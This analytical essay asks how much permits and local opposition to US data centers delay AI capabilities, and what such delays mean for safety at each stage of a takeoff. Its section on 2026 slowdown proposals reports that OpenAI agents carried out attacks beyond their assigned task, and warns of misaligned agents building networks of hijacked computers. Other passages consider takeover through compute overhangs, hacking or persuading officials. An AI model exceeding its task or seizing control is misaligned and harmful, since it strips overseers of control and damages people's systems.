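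In April, the Financial Times used SynMax's analysis of satellite images to report that almost 40% of US data center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that major projects involving Microsoft and OpenAI were expected to miss their dates by more than three months, though the companies denied it.

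Missing an announced date means little if the date was never realistic. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, make this objection in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They say that Sightline's data lean toward large, publicly announced projects, many from newcomers without financing or equipment. In Texas, companies had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large new loads by April 2026, on a grid whose record peak demand is about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues class 311 gigawatts of these requests as phantom demand, and canceling phantom projects does not reduce the compute available to AI developers.

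Over six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast for capacity at the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% for data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves and by less than 5% for those that other firms build and lease out. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, so it has a reason to call its competitors careless. But it checks individual filings against satellite images, which is a better method for this purpose than adding up press releases.

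### How much of the delay is legal

None of these publishers says what share of the delayed megawatts is late for legal reasons. Hiar reports that Sightline attributes the delays to a combination of power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment. SynMax cannot separate these causes, because its method, described in *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did*, uses no permit reviews or interviews. One building it tracks was due to open on June 30, 2026, but crews didn't clear the land until September 2025 and put up the first structures the following March. SynMax now expects it to open in April 2027. A refused rezoning is unlikely to be the cause, since construction had started, but a late air permit or a shortage of electricians could be.

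Knuhtsen and colleagues sort delays into unrealistic announcements, optimistic schedules at real projects, and permitting or local opposition at well-funded ones. They consider the last group rare. For example, a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius had an optimistic schedule. Its developer promised the first 50 megawatts in four months, but late suppliers delayed it by two months, and installing the cooling equipment then took longer than planned. The phase took about ten or eleven months, which is still fast.

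The best example of legal delay is a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that Stack Infrastructure and Oracle are developing for Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. The site was going to run on its own gas turbines. The applicant split them into two power systems and promised to keep each just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for the most demanding air permit. State officials found that the two systems could emit up to 521 and 388 tons and considered the promised limits too close to the threshold to enforce. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, they ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July.

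Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and proposed fuel cells, which emit much less. But the fuel cells needed gas from a pipeline that had not been built. The New Mexico State Land Office had already refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May FERC opened a full review. In June Oracle still told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. Even this delay is partly physical, because the pipeline still has to be built.

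Masley observes that no local block has stopped a frontier training campus. Nobody has stopped this one either, but it may open about two years late, and a delay at a company like OpenAI would matter for a takeoff.

Counting moratoriums overstates how much capacity they have removed. At least four Indiana counties had enacted one by April, and none of them had a data center. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide halt, had less than 5 megawatts planned. Some places now adopt them before any developer arrives. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month halt without having received a proposal, and Independence County, Arkansas, whose halt runs through 2031.

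Legal friction therefore probably accounts for a small part of the capacity missing in 2026, but its effect on later years could be larger. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so many of the sites that counties are refusing now would not have opened before about 2030. A stable capacity forecast for December 2026 is weak evidence about capacity in 2030.

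### Why time horizon growth could follow compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a way to estimate how much slower growth in compute would slow growth in AI ability. It measures ability by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

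In their model, time horizon depends on the compute that a developer uses for training, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. An algorithm that achieves the same result with half the compute doubles the efficiency. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and these need compute too. Whitfill and colleagues write the two relationships as:

- *Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)
- d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

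Here *Y* is time horizon, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *C* is training compute and *E* is experimental compute. The function *F* converts effective training compute into time horizon. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. The larger λ is, the more extra experiments help.

Dividing the second relationship by *A* shows that algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. This rate falls when *A*^β grows faster than *E*^λ and rises when *A*^β grows more slowly, so it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that most of this adjustment takes months if compute keeps growing at its past rate.

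Suppose that developers also keep the same split between training and experiments. Both kinds of compute then grow at the same rate as total research compute, and the result is:

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The term γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Time horizon and research compute have both grown steadily since 2019, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon, so a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

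The model assumes that better algorithms come from compute, so they cannot make up for blocked construction. The steady trends do not prove this assumption. The number of researchers and the money spent on them could also have grown steadily over those years, and either could have driven the same progress.

Whitfill and colleagues ran a limited test with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute, so comparing them helps to isolate γ. Time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute on logarithmic scales, and a single slope fitted both families fairly well. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, the fit explained about 91% of the variation, or about 95% after correcting for how efficiently developers had used the compute.

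The test covered about four orders of magnitude of compute, but most time horizons were estimated from other benchmark scores. Gains also seemed to level off among the largest AI models. If they do, losing some compute at the frontier would matter less than the model implies. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive and note that other models could also fit it.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. It extends the growth rate projected for 2029–2030 to later years. On these assumptions, AI systems complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. It is longer because AI takes longer to reach 80% anyway, so more of the wait falls in the years of slow growth.

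Those seven years result from a lasting slowdown in one company's planned spending, in a scenario that Whitfill and colleagues call primarily illustrative. They are not an estimate of the delay that permits cause. The part useful for studying legal friction is the link between compute growth and capability growth, which also applies to smaller disruptions.

### From blocked capacity to days of delay

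The research organization Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. If that is the normal rate for a frontier developer, a company that starts with 100 units of compute would add 120 in a year and end with 220. If the law blocks 20% of those additions and nobody replaces them, the company loses 24 units and ends the year with 196, so its compute grows by a factor of 1.96 instead of 2.2.

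At the normal rate, compute takes about 53 days to grow from 196 to 220. If growth returns to normal the following year, the company stays about 53 days behind where it would have been. Under the proportional model, its time horizons also lag by about 53 days, apart from a short adjustment period. If the blocked sites open later, the gap closes.

Blocking a share *f* of a year's additions causes a delay of ln(*g* ÷ (*g* − *f*(*g* − 1))) ÷ ln *g* years, where *g* is the normal annual growth factor. The table uses *g* = 2.2.

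| Share of one year's additions blocked and not replaced | Growth that year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.199 times | 6 hours |
| 1% | 2.188 times | 2.5 days |
| 5% | 2.14 times | 13 days |
| 20% | 1.96 times | 53 days |
| 50% | 1.6 times | 147 days |
| 100% | none | 1 year |

The growth rate matters less than it seems to. Epoch AI derives its figure of 2.2 from spending, but computing power grows faster than spending because a dollar buys more of it each year. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues use, OpenAI's research compute, measured in operations, grew at nearly the same rate as time horizon. Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, blocking 20% of the additions delays capabilities by 46 days.

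The share blocked is much less certain. Knuhtsen and colleagues revised expected capacity at the end of 2026 by 1% to 5%, depending on the type of data center. If a frontier developer's total compute fell short by the same percentages, equipment and legal constraints together would cause a delay of about 5 to 24 days.

Dollar totals give a higher estimate. Data Center Watch counted $198 billion of blocked or delayed projects in the first half of 2026. If 28% of that value was blocked outright, as in its earlier report, the blocked projects were worth about $56 billion. Tom's Hardware puts expected capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $745 billion for the year, or about $370 billion per half. Opposition would then have blocked about 15% of new investment, delaying AI capabilities by 39 days.

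That estimate is probably too high, because it treats the full value of each project as spending due this year and assumes that every project would otherwise have gone ahead. It also assumes that frontier developers lose the same share as everyone else, but Knuhtsen and colleagues report that leading companies hold land in several places and pay in advance for equipment, which suggests that smaller firms bear more of the loss. Leaving out projects that are only late lowers the estimate, though a site that opens a few months late causes a much smaller loss than one that never opens.

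### What a ban in one state would cost

Arvind Narayanan's estimate is much lower, at 5 to 10 hours of delay for a one-year ban in one state, even though it assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley reports the estimate without the calculation, but the formula above can be used to work out how much compute the ban would have to block. If compute grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, a delay of 5 to 10 hours means that the ban blocks 0.08% to 0.17% of one year's new compute.

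S&P Global expects US data centers to draw 82.3 gigawatts from utilities in 2026, up 28% in a year, which implies growth of about 18 gigawatts. Between 0.08% and 0.17% of that growth is 15 to 30 megawatts, less than the smallest project New York's pause covers. For comparison, if growth were spread evenly over the fifty states, each would account for 2% of it, and a ban in one state would delay AI capabilities by about five days.

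Narayanan's estimate is therefore plausible for a state like Maine, but it looks too low for one that hosts a large share of new AI data centers. A state with 10% of the additions would delay developers by 26 days if it blocked them all and nobody replaced them. His estimate could be right for a big state if compute matters much less to progress than the proportional model implies, or if the ban allowed projects already under construction to finish.

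Masley's broader point still holds after the correction. Even the 26-day delay would require a major state to stop all construction and every developer to give up instead of moving, which he considers unrealistic. A single state's ban is unlikely to give safety researchers more than a few weeks.

### Delays that repeat

A one-time block causes a fixed delay, but the delay grows if a rule slows every project. If the law blocked 20% of compute additions every year, compute would grow 1.96-fold a year, and a developer would need about three and a half years to make three years' worth of normal progress. That six-month delay would be more than three times the delay from a single year of blocking.

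Epoch AI's work on lead times shows how AI capabilities could be delayed even if no one refuses a project. Lead time is the time between planning a new AI model and releasing it. Renting a small amount of compute takes almost no time. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data center for around $3 billion takes one to two years, and building a very large data center or its power plant takes two to three. A project costing around $300 billion would also need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

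Longer lead times slow growth because investors want to see returns. Epoch AI expects them to wait to see what the AI from one step earns before paying for the next. If the current trend continued, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI expects it around 2035.

Permits can lengthen each of these steps. At growth of 2.2 times a year, a tenfold increase takes about 2.9 years. Adding six months to every such step would stretch it to 3.4 years and reduce growth to 1.96 times a year, the same as blocking a fifth of each year's additions. Even if no data center is refused, legal delays could therefore slow AI as much as refusing many of them would, provided the legal step holds projects up and investors do wait.

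Both conditions are doubtful. Epoch AI points out that developers can start on permits before they raise the money, so the two waits can overlap. It also notes that xAI built its first Memphis data center in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. Federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, but Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle under current politics.

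Investors have not yet shown much caution either. According to Tom's Hardware, the largest cloud companies have spent over $1 trillion on data infrastructure since 2023 and expect to spend $745 billion in 2026 alone. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that a slowdown in a company's total compute might not immediately slow its training runs, because the company could keep scaling them up fivefold a year for another year or two by taking compute from other uses. Any effect of construction delays on the next generation of models is therefore likely to come late.

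### Can better software replace missing buildings?

The critics argue that AI can keep improving on existing hardware through better algorithms and better agent software, the programs around a model that let it use tools and check its work. Progress since 2024 gives this argument some support. METR reported in January 2026 that time horizons had been doubling about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months over the longer period. A later correction reduced the scores of recent models by up to 20%, so the true pace may be a little slower.

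If time horizon growth is strictly proportional to compute growth, compute growth should have sped up just as much. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on compute rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to roughly $13 billion in mid-2025, which is fast but not a doubling every three months. Something else probably contributed, such as better training methods or developers using more of their compute for training. The acceleration also makes the dates in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast look too late, because they extended the older trend.

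Faster software progress shortens the delay from blocked construction but doesn't eliminate it, because better software would also arrive in a world without permit delays. Software could cancel the delay only if the compute shortage led developers to find improvements sooner. Suppose growth in compute accounts for only half of the growth in time horizon. A developer that lost 20% of one year's compute additions would still have weaker models, but it would close the gap twice as fast, and the delay would fall from 53 days to about 27.

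Agent software is the hardest part of AI progress to slow by limiting construction. A basic agent program is a few hundred lines of code, and the instructions that tell an agent how to do a job are ordinary text files, so people can write both without zoning approval. Early results suggest that good instructions written by people raise agents' success rates by about 16 percentage points with no change to the model.

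Using that software still takes compute. If an agent completes a task half the time and a reliable test shows whether it succeeded, letting it try twice raises the success rate to 75% but may double the compute used. Developers also have to run agents many times to find out which instructions work. These gains are harder to get when inference is scarce, although the experiments need far less compute than training a new frontier model. The gains may also flatten out. One rough guess puts the total improvement available from a fixed model at two to three times, after which progress would depend on better models again.

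The bigger uncertainty is whether AI systems can replace the compute that algorithm research uses. Whitfill and colleagues assume they cannot, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, and they say their model holds only until one begins. In an appendix, they add researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress. Their original result stands if growth in the research workforce and growth in compute slow together. But if AI systems make the workforce grow quickly while compute does not, algorithms can keep improving, and each blocked data center delays progress by less.

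How much AI researchers would shorten the delay depends on whether thinking and experiments are complements, which is unsettled. The appendix uses a formula in which extra researchers can always make up for some missing experiments, so it would overstate their help if the two are complements. AI researchers also need chips, so a company short of data centers can run fewer of them unless more efficient software lets it fit more copies on the same machines.

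## When in a takeoff a delay is worth most

The same 53-day delay could matter a great deal for safety or hardly at all, depending on when it comes. Years before AI can do AI research, it gives people extra time with systems from which they may learn little about the dangerous ones. When AI systems are quickly designing their own successors, 53 days might be a large part of the time anyone has to notice a problem and act. Later, if robots are building factories, growth will depend on land and power plants, and permits may slow it more than they slowed research.

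### Before AI does most AI research

An overhang is a stock of chips, money or better algorithms that builds up during a delay and allows a sudden jump when the delay ends. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and normally grows 2.2-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI's figures imply. It would have 220 units after one year and 484 after two. Suppose a government then bans new installations for the first year. The table shows what happens if the developer stores some of the 120 units it would have added that year, as chips in a warehouse or money to buy them, installs them as soon as the ban ends, and then grows at the normal rate.

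| Stored during the freeze | Compute just after the freeze | Compute one year later | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 220 | 1 year |
| Half of the missing units | 160 | 352 | 5 months |
| All of the missing units | 220 | 484 | None |

In the last row, the developer gets a normal year's growth all at once. It never gets ahead of where it would have been without the freeze, but it and its regulators see fewer intermediate models. The freeze lengthens the early period and shortens the later one, which makes the transition more dangerous if time in the later period is worth more.

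Permits are unlikely to produce the last row. A chip factory cannot save its unused capacity for next year, so if developers order fewer chips because they have nowhere to put them, the chips they would have ordered are never made. Chips in a warehouse lose value as newer ones arrive. A developer that skipped a generation of models would also have less experience when it trained the next one, and less revenue to pay for it. Money is the easiest thing to store, but the developer still has to use it to construct buildings.

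Ordinary legal delays also end at different times for different sites, since a court in Michigan and a planning board in Virginia have no reason to let their projects proceed in the same week. A moratorium with a fixed end date is closer to the freeze in the example, because developers can buy land, finish designs and order transformers while they wait.

### Grace's case for slowing down and Shah's objections

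Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who feared extinction had dismissed the idea of slowing AI too quickly. She thought that even huge efforts might gain only a couple of years, but that this could still be worthwhile. Safety researchers and officials would get more work done, and relations between countries might change enough to allow an agreement that had looked impossible. Public opinion can also move fast, as it did in February 2020, so during one extra year people might be persuaded to allow several more.

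Her argument suits permits well because she thought rules could slow things down without being wise. She wrote that ignorant regulations hold up whole industries every day, usually by accident. She also listed valuable technologies that caution had delayed, including a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year by her figure. US regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. The example supports her claim that societies can hold back useful technology, but it also suggests how many people can die because of a delay.

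Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised two main objections to slowing down. He thought delay would build overhangs in both hardware and algorithms, which would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over once someone built one. He also expected delay to penalize careful developers most. If safety advocates won public support and governments limited compute for companies that say they are building human-level AI, the limits might bind the companies with safety teams and miss a company that dismisses the danger and says it only makes powerful tools. Shah's personal reason was that he would rather spend his limited effort on making AI safe than on trying to prevent it.

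The overhang objection is stronger against limits on training than against blocked construction. If a law stops developers from training new models while data centers keep opening, a huge stock of chips will be available to run a dangerous model when somebody trains one. Refusing to rezone land for a data center keeps the stock of working chips smaller, so fewer copies of that model could run at once.

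Other writers on AI safety forums reply that slowing AI would also slow the growth of the hardware stock, because demand from AI developers now funds new chip production and has encouraged companies to restart nuclear power plants. The overhang argument works best if hardware keeps getting cheaper whatever happens in AI.

The effect of a shortage on algorithms is harder to settle. Some people expect that developers who can't get more chips would look harder for efficient methods, and that a few of those methods would work even better once chips became available again. Others doubt this because developers already have strong reasons to look for them. If the first group is right, a shortage of buildings could leave a developer with better algorithms than it would have had without one, and ending the shortage would cause a larger jump than the table accounts for.

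Shah's second objection also applies only partly to permits. A zoning board treats careful and careless developers alike, regardless of how they describe their products. But a developer that waits for its permits can fall behind one that builds without them, so legal friction can still favor the less careful company.

Grace answered the fear of falling behind with a simple model of two competing developers. In one version, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one developer puts all its effort into speed. The other can do safety work, and half of the benefit also goes to its rival. With Grace's numbers, the second developer should put everything into safety, even though this cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than winning. Grace calls her models flawed, and the numbers are invented. The argument also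 depends on the slower developer producing safety work that others can use, whereas a developer that loses a year to a zoning dispute gives up its lead without producing any.

### Why later time may be worth more

Grace acknowledged that it might be better to save any slowing for later. If safety research works best on advanced systems, and a country or company can delay for only a limited time, then delaying early uses up time that would help more later. One reader of her essay guessed that a year with fairly advanced AI would be worth about ten times as much to safety research as a year with the AI of 2022. At that rate, a 53-day delay early on would be worth about as much as a five-day delay later.

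The history of the field gives this view some support. Before the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general system to test and worked mostly on theory and small experiments. Critics of an early pause argue that little of this work turned out to apply to modern AI. Others argue that people need time to discard bad theories and think of better ones, and that late effort cannot replace those years. Both arguments could be partly right, but theories are easier to discard when researchers have a system to test them on.

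In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and timing is central to his case. He thinks the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause came too early. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei wrote that the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or carry out deception and cyberattacks, and that studying their alignment felt to him like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models, so a six-month pause would be more useful now.

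That view is convenient for a company that did not pause in 2023, but people who accept it should also place a low value on most of the delay that permits caused before about 2025.

### While AI does the research

Once AI systems do most AI research, the number of researchers depends on the number of chips. Davidson and Hadshar expect a developer to be able to run millions of copies of a powerful system as soon as it has trained one. Suppose a developer uses half of its chips to run 1 million AI researchers and the other half for their experiments. With half as many chips, it could run 500,000 researchers at the same speed and half as many experiments.

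How much this slows progress depends on how well the copies work in parallel. Suppose research output is proportional to compute raised to the power λ. If λ is 1, half the chips produce half the output. If λ is 0.5, because many copies repeat each other's work, half the chips still produce about 71% of the output. Halving compute multiplies the time needed for each improvement by 2^λ. This holds even if each improvement speeds up the next, because the developer with fewer chips makes the same improvements, but takes longer over each one.

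| Length of the fast phase with all the chips | With half the chips, λ = 1 | With half the chips, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 months | 17 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | About 4 months |

Whether researchers and experiments are complements matters less here than it did for the earlier estimates, because both shrink together. The length of the phase matters more. A chip shortage that adds a year to a 12-month phase adds at most three months to a 3-month phase, so it delays the fastest takeoffs least, and those are the ones people fear most.

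A delay just before the fast phase could plausibly leave a developer with half the chips it expected. If its chip stock grows 2.2-fold a year, a complete freeze during the year before the fast phase would leave it with 100 units instead of 220. Blocking 20% of that year's additions, which is closer to what permits might achieve, would leave it with 196 and lengthen a 12-month fast phase by about three to six weeks.

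A freeze on new data centers would have to start before the fast phase of takeoff, because a data center can take years to approve and build, and refusing one later would hardly affect that phase. The worst time for the freeze to end would be just as AI takes over the research, because developers would then install their stored chips in the months when extra copies of the AI speed up progress most.

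Halving the stock might also not slow research at all. Suppose a developer with 100 units uses 25 for research and 75 to serve customers. If it had only 50, it could keep 25 for research and cut service to customers by two-thirds. The lost revenue would make the next data center harder to pay for, but a phase lasting a few months might end before that mattered. Extra copies would also help little if progress depended on long experiments whose steps had to happen in order.

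A chip shortage affects safety research too. Suppose a developer assigns a tenth of its AI researchers to safety. With half the chips, it has half as many safety researchers. If λ is 1, they work for twice as long before the models reach a given level of ability, so they do the same total work. If λ is 0.5, they do only about 70% as much. The delay therefore adds no safety work by AI researchers and may reduce it.

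A delay gives people time to read the results, test one model before using it to build the next, and warn a government that needs weeks to respond. That could be very valuable, since people need time to make decisions no matter how many AI researchers are running. But a developer that moved chips from improving its models to studying them would gain both that time and extra safety work.

### When growth moves into factories

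Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them work and advise them. AI would also plan whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better individual work would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones would double it again. They round the combined gain to about tenfold.

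Building permits do little to restrict AI advice that workers hear through a phone. Labor and privacy laws might slow this stage sooner than zoning would. Permits would matter more if a factory tried to produce ten times as much, because an air permit that caps its emissions would force it to find a cleaner process or apply for a new permit.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly the robots could multiply by comparing what American manufacturers produce with the value of their buildings and machines. Manufacturers add about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of buildings and machines, so manufacturing could reproduce itself in roughly two years if it made only more factories. AI management might cut that time by a factor of two to four, although other costs would lengthen it. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively settle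 on a doubling time of about a year at first, though elsewhere in the same note they say "a few years". The world's most recent doubling of robots took six years.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. In the third stage, very small machines would build other machines atom by atom. As a rough guide to the limit on growth, Davidson and Hadshar note that in good conditions a population of fruit flies can double in days and a population of rats in about six weeks.

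Legal delays might slow physical growth more than AI research. Suppose, for example, that robots take a year to double at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, would take about 5.4 years. If each doubling also needed new sites, and building couldn't start until a six-month approval ended, the same growth would take about 10.4 years. The approval would make the first doubling 50% longer, but the tenth would need six months of approval for six or seven weeks of building.

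Legal delay has more effect as physical growth speeds up, whereas a chip shortage adds less time to a faster research phase. A developer can install a better algorithm overnight in a building that already has its permits, but a steel company must apply for more permits to double the furnaces at an existing plant.

The calculation assumes that companies must wait for each approval in turn. But they could apply for many sites in advance, and one rezoning might cover a whole industrial district. Davidson and Hadshar also expect a period when companies convert existing factories to make robots, which would require fewer new sites. Governments could also change the law, particularly if they came to see robot production as important to military strength.

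Energy production would eventually need a great deal of land. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots. Even perfect solar panels would need about a sixth of the world's land to collect that much. Landowners who refused to sell could slow growth on that scale, if their property rights were still enforced.

Two of the reasons Davidson and Hadshar give for why the speed of an industrial explosion matters concern who ends up in control. In a fast explosion, a country that led in AI and robots could quickly gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and an AI that needed control of new factories and machines to overthrow humanity could do so sooner. Slow permits might therefore protect people even after research in existing buildings had advanced quickly. They would not protect against an AI that could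 gain control by hacking existing systems or persuading officials.

The same rules would also delay benefits. Cheap physical labor could relieve hunger and disease, and Davidson and Hadshar think it could give everyone the comfort that only the richest people have now. A six-month approval process delays a medicine factory as much as a drone factory. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, takes this harm seriously and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. A rule that slowed only dangerous production would do less harm, but a permit for an ordinary factory rarely depends on whether its production is dangerous.

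### Friction and the slowdowns proposed in 2026

Amodei wants to slow development before models reach critical abilities. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks "even an extra year or two" beforehand could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. He wants time for testing, safer day-to-day operations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

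He gave two reasons for acting now. AI systems have begun to help build their successors, and OpenAI's agents carried out attacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He warned that within six to twelve months, stronger misaligned agents could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Permits cause much less delay than Amodei is asking for. The earlier estimate of 5 to 24 days, for legal and equipment shortages together, is at most about 7% of a year. The timing is also wrong for his purpose, because many of the sites that counties refused in 2026 would not have opened until about 2030, while his warning concerned the next twelve months. Those refusals will do little to slow a fast phase that comes before 2030. They may reduce the compute available at the start of a later one, but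 county boards did not refuse the sites for that reason.

Amodei proposes three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators are what ties the delay to safety, because they could report whether a company was following its stated practices.

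Nothing comparable happens when a developer waits for a zoning decision. It may use the months to test its models or to improve its algorithms and be ready for a jump when the power arrives, and the neighbors who delayed it would have no way of knowing which.

A deliberate slowdown, unlike a lawsuit over a rezoning, needs the agreement of people with strong reasons to keep building AI. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators and that Musk wrote "Dario is right", but neither endorsed the whole plan. Anthropic was preparing for a possible public offering at the time, and xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster. Governments were even less willing. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and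 that China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

Supporters of a deliberate slowdown also disagree about how much time is needed. In a second essay on November 30, Amodei said that the right choices could make the risks "very small" and that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic is still racing toward superintelligence while it tries to set an example, which encourages its rivals to race too. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risks very small would take many years. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing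 to China.

In Lifland's argument, an early delay is valuable as a signal, regardless of how much researchers can learn from current models. But the signal works only if the other side can see that the delay is intentional. Chinese officials could learn something from American companies deciding to stop training, but very little from a Michigan judge postponing a hearing over missing letters.

A government could use building law to choose when a delay happens. Connecting electricity is among the last steps in building a data center, so a rule that nobody may switch on a large site until its operator passes a safety review could take effect within months, whereas refusing land would take years to have an effect. The delay would then be deliberate, and officials would have to say what the operator must prove. But the rule would not cover data centers that already had power, where the fast phase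 would probably begin.

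## Where blocked projects go

A blocked data center delays AI only if nobody builds the same capacity somewhere else. If the law blocked a fifth of one year's new compute and developers replaced none of it, they would fall about 53 days behind. If they quickly replaced half, the delay would be about 26 days. Moving a blocked project elsewhere, or displacement, could also do harm if less care is taken there. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* gives only one example of such a move, xAI's from Memphis across the state line, but several other refused projects can also be traced.

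### Projects that moved, shrank or ended

In 2023 the developer Tract applied to build Project Range, a $14 billion campus of nearly 30 buildings on county land near Buckeye, Arizona. Planners in Buckeye and a neighboring city objected to the buildings' height and said the project did not suit the area. Neither city had a veto, but Tract withdrew in April 2024 before any public hearing, according to Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, a study for the climate consulting firm Carbon Direct. That August, Buckeye's council unanimously approved a $20 billion Tract campus on nearly 2,000 acres, at a site that Data Center Dynamics describes as close to the old one. ABC15 reports that the city also agreed to reimburse up to $50 million of infrastructure costs once the project had earned the city $60 million.

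City planners opposed Tract's first site, and Tract withdrew its proposal. Four months later, the same city approved a larger site, so Tract did not need to find a less careful government.

After Tucson refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a planned data center, the project went ahead on the same land under county authority. Beale Infrastructure, which had wanted the annexation, planned up to ten buildings, costing $3.6 billion, on 290 acres just outside the city. The city council's vote in August 2025 was unanimous, but county supervisors had already approved the rezoning and the sale of the land, so Beale proceeded without the city, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). One supervisor said the county could justify stopping the sale only if evidence of crime or fraud emerged. Crews had started work on the site by April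 2026, according to Schutte's *Site Work Begins at Project Blue Data Center Near Houghton and I-10* (2026).

The refusal changed the terms. Tucson lost a $100 million investment in its reclaimed water system, according to New Project Media's *Tucson, AZ ends USD 3.6bn AWS-linked Project Blue, plans new regulations*. But Beale switched to air cooling, which uses much less water. It also promised the county $15 million in community investments and enough renewable energy to match the site's use, AZBEX reports. The new cooling system apparently led Amazon, the expected customer, to drop out, according to Construction Reporter's *Giant Project Blue Project in Arizona Moving Forward*. Residents who had worried about water got much of what they wanted, although air cooling usually uses more electricity.

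The developer CRG withdrew a 440-acre proposal in St. Charles, Missouri, in August 2025, after residents protested its secrecy. By November it was pursuing land in Festus, on the other side of St. Louis, KCUR (2025) reported. According to a timeline in the Jefferson County Leader, the Festus council adopted rules for data centers on October 27, annexed about 240 acres on November 10 and rezoned about 370 acres on November 24. The project met opposition there too, and voters later removed several council members who had supported it. In June 2026 CRG (2026) presented a design that was smaller than the city's rules allowed, with wider setbacks and a cooling system that reuses its water.

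A developer can also try several states and lose a site in each, as Diode Ventures did in Missouri, Virginia and Texas. Aldermen in Peculiar, Missouri, voted 6 to 0 in April 2024 to approve a rezoning for Diode, then removed data centers from the town's zoning code six months later. Diode also gave up a 515-acre campus in Charles City County, Virginia, according to Virginia Business. In July 2026 it dropped a site in East Texas after thousands of people signed a petition, the Texas Tribune (2026) reports. These may have been separate projects for separate customers.

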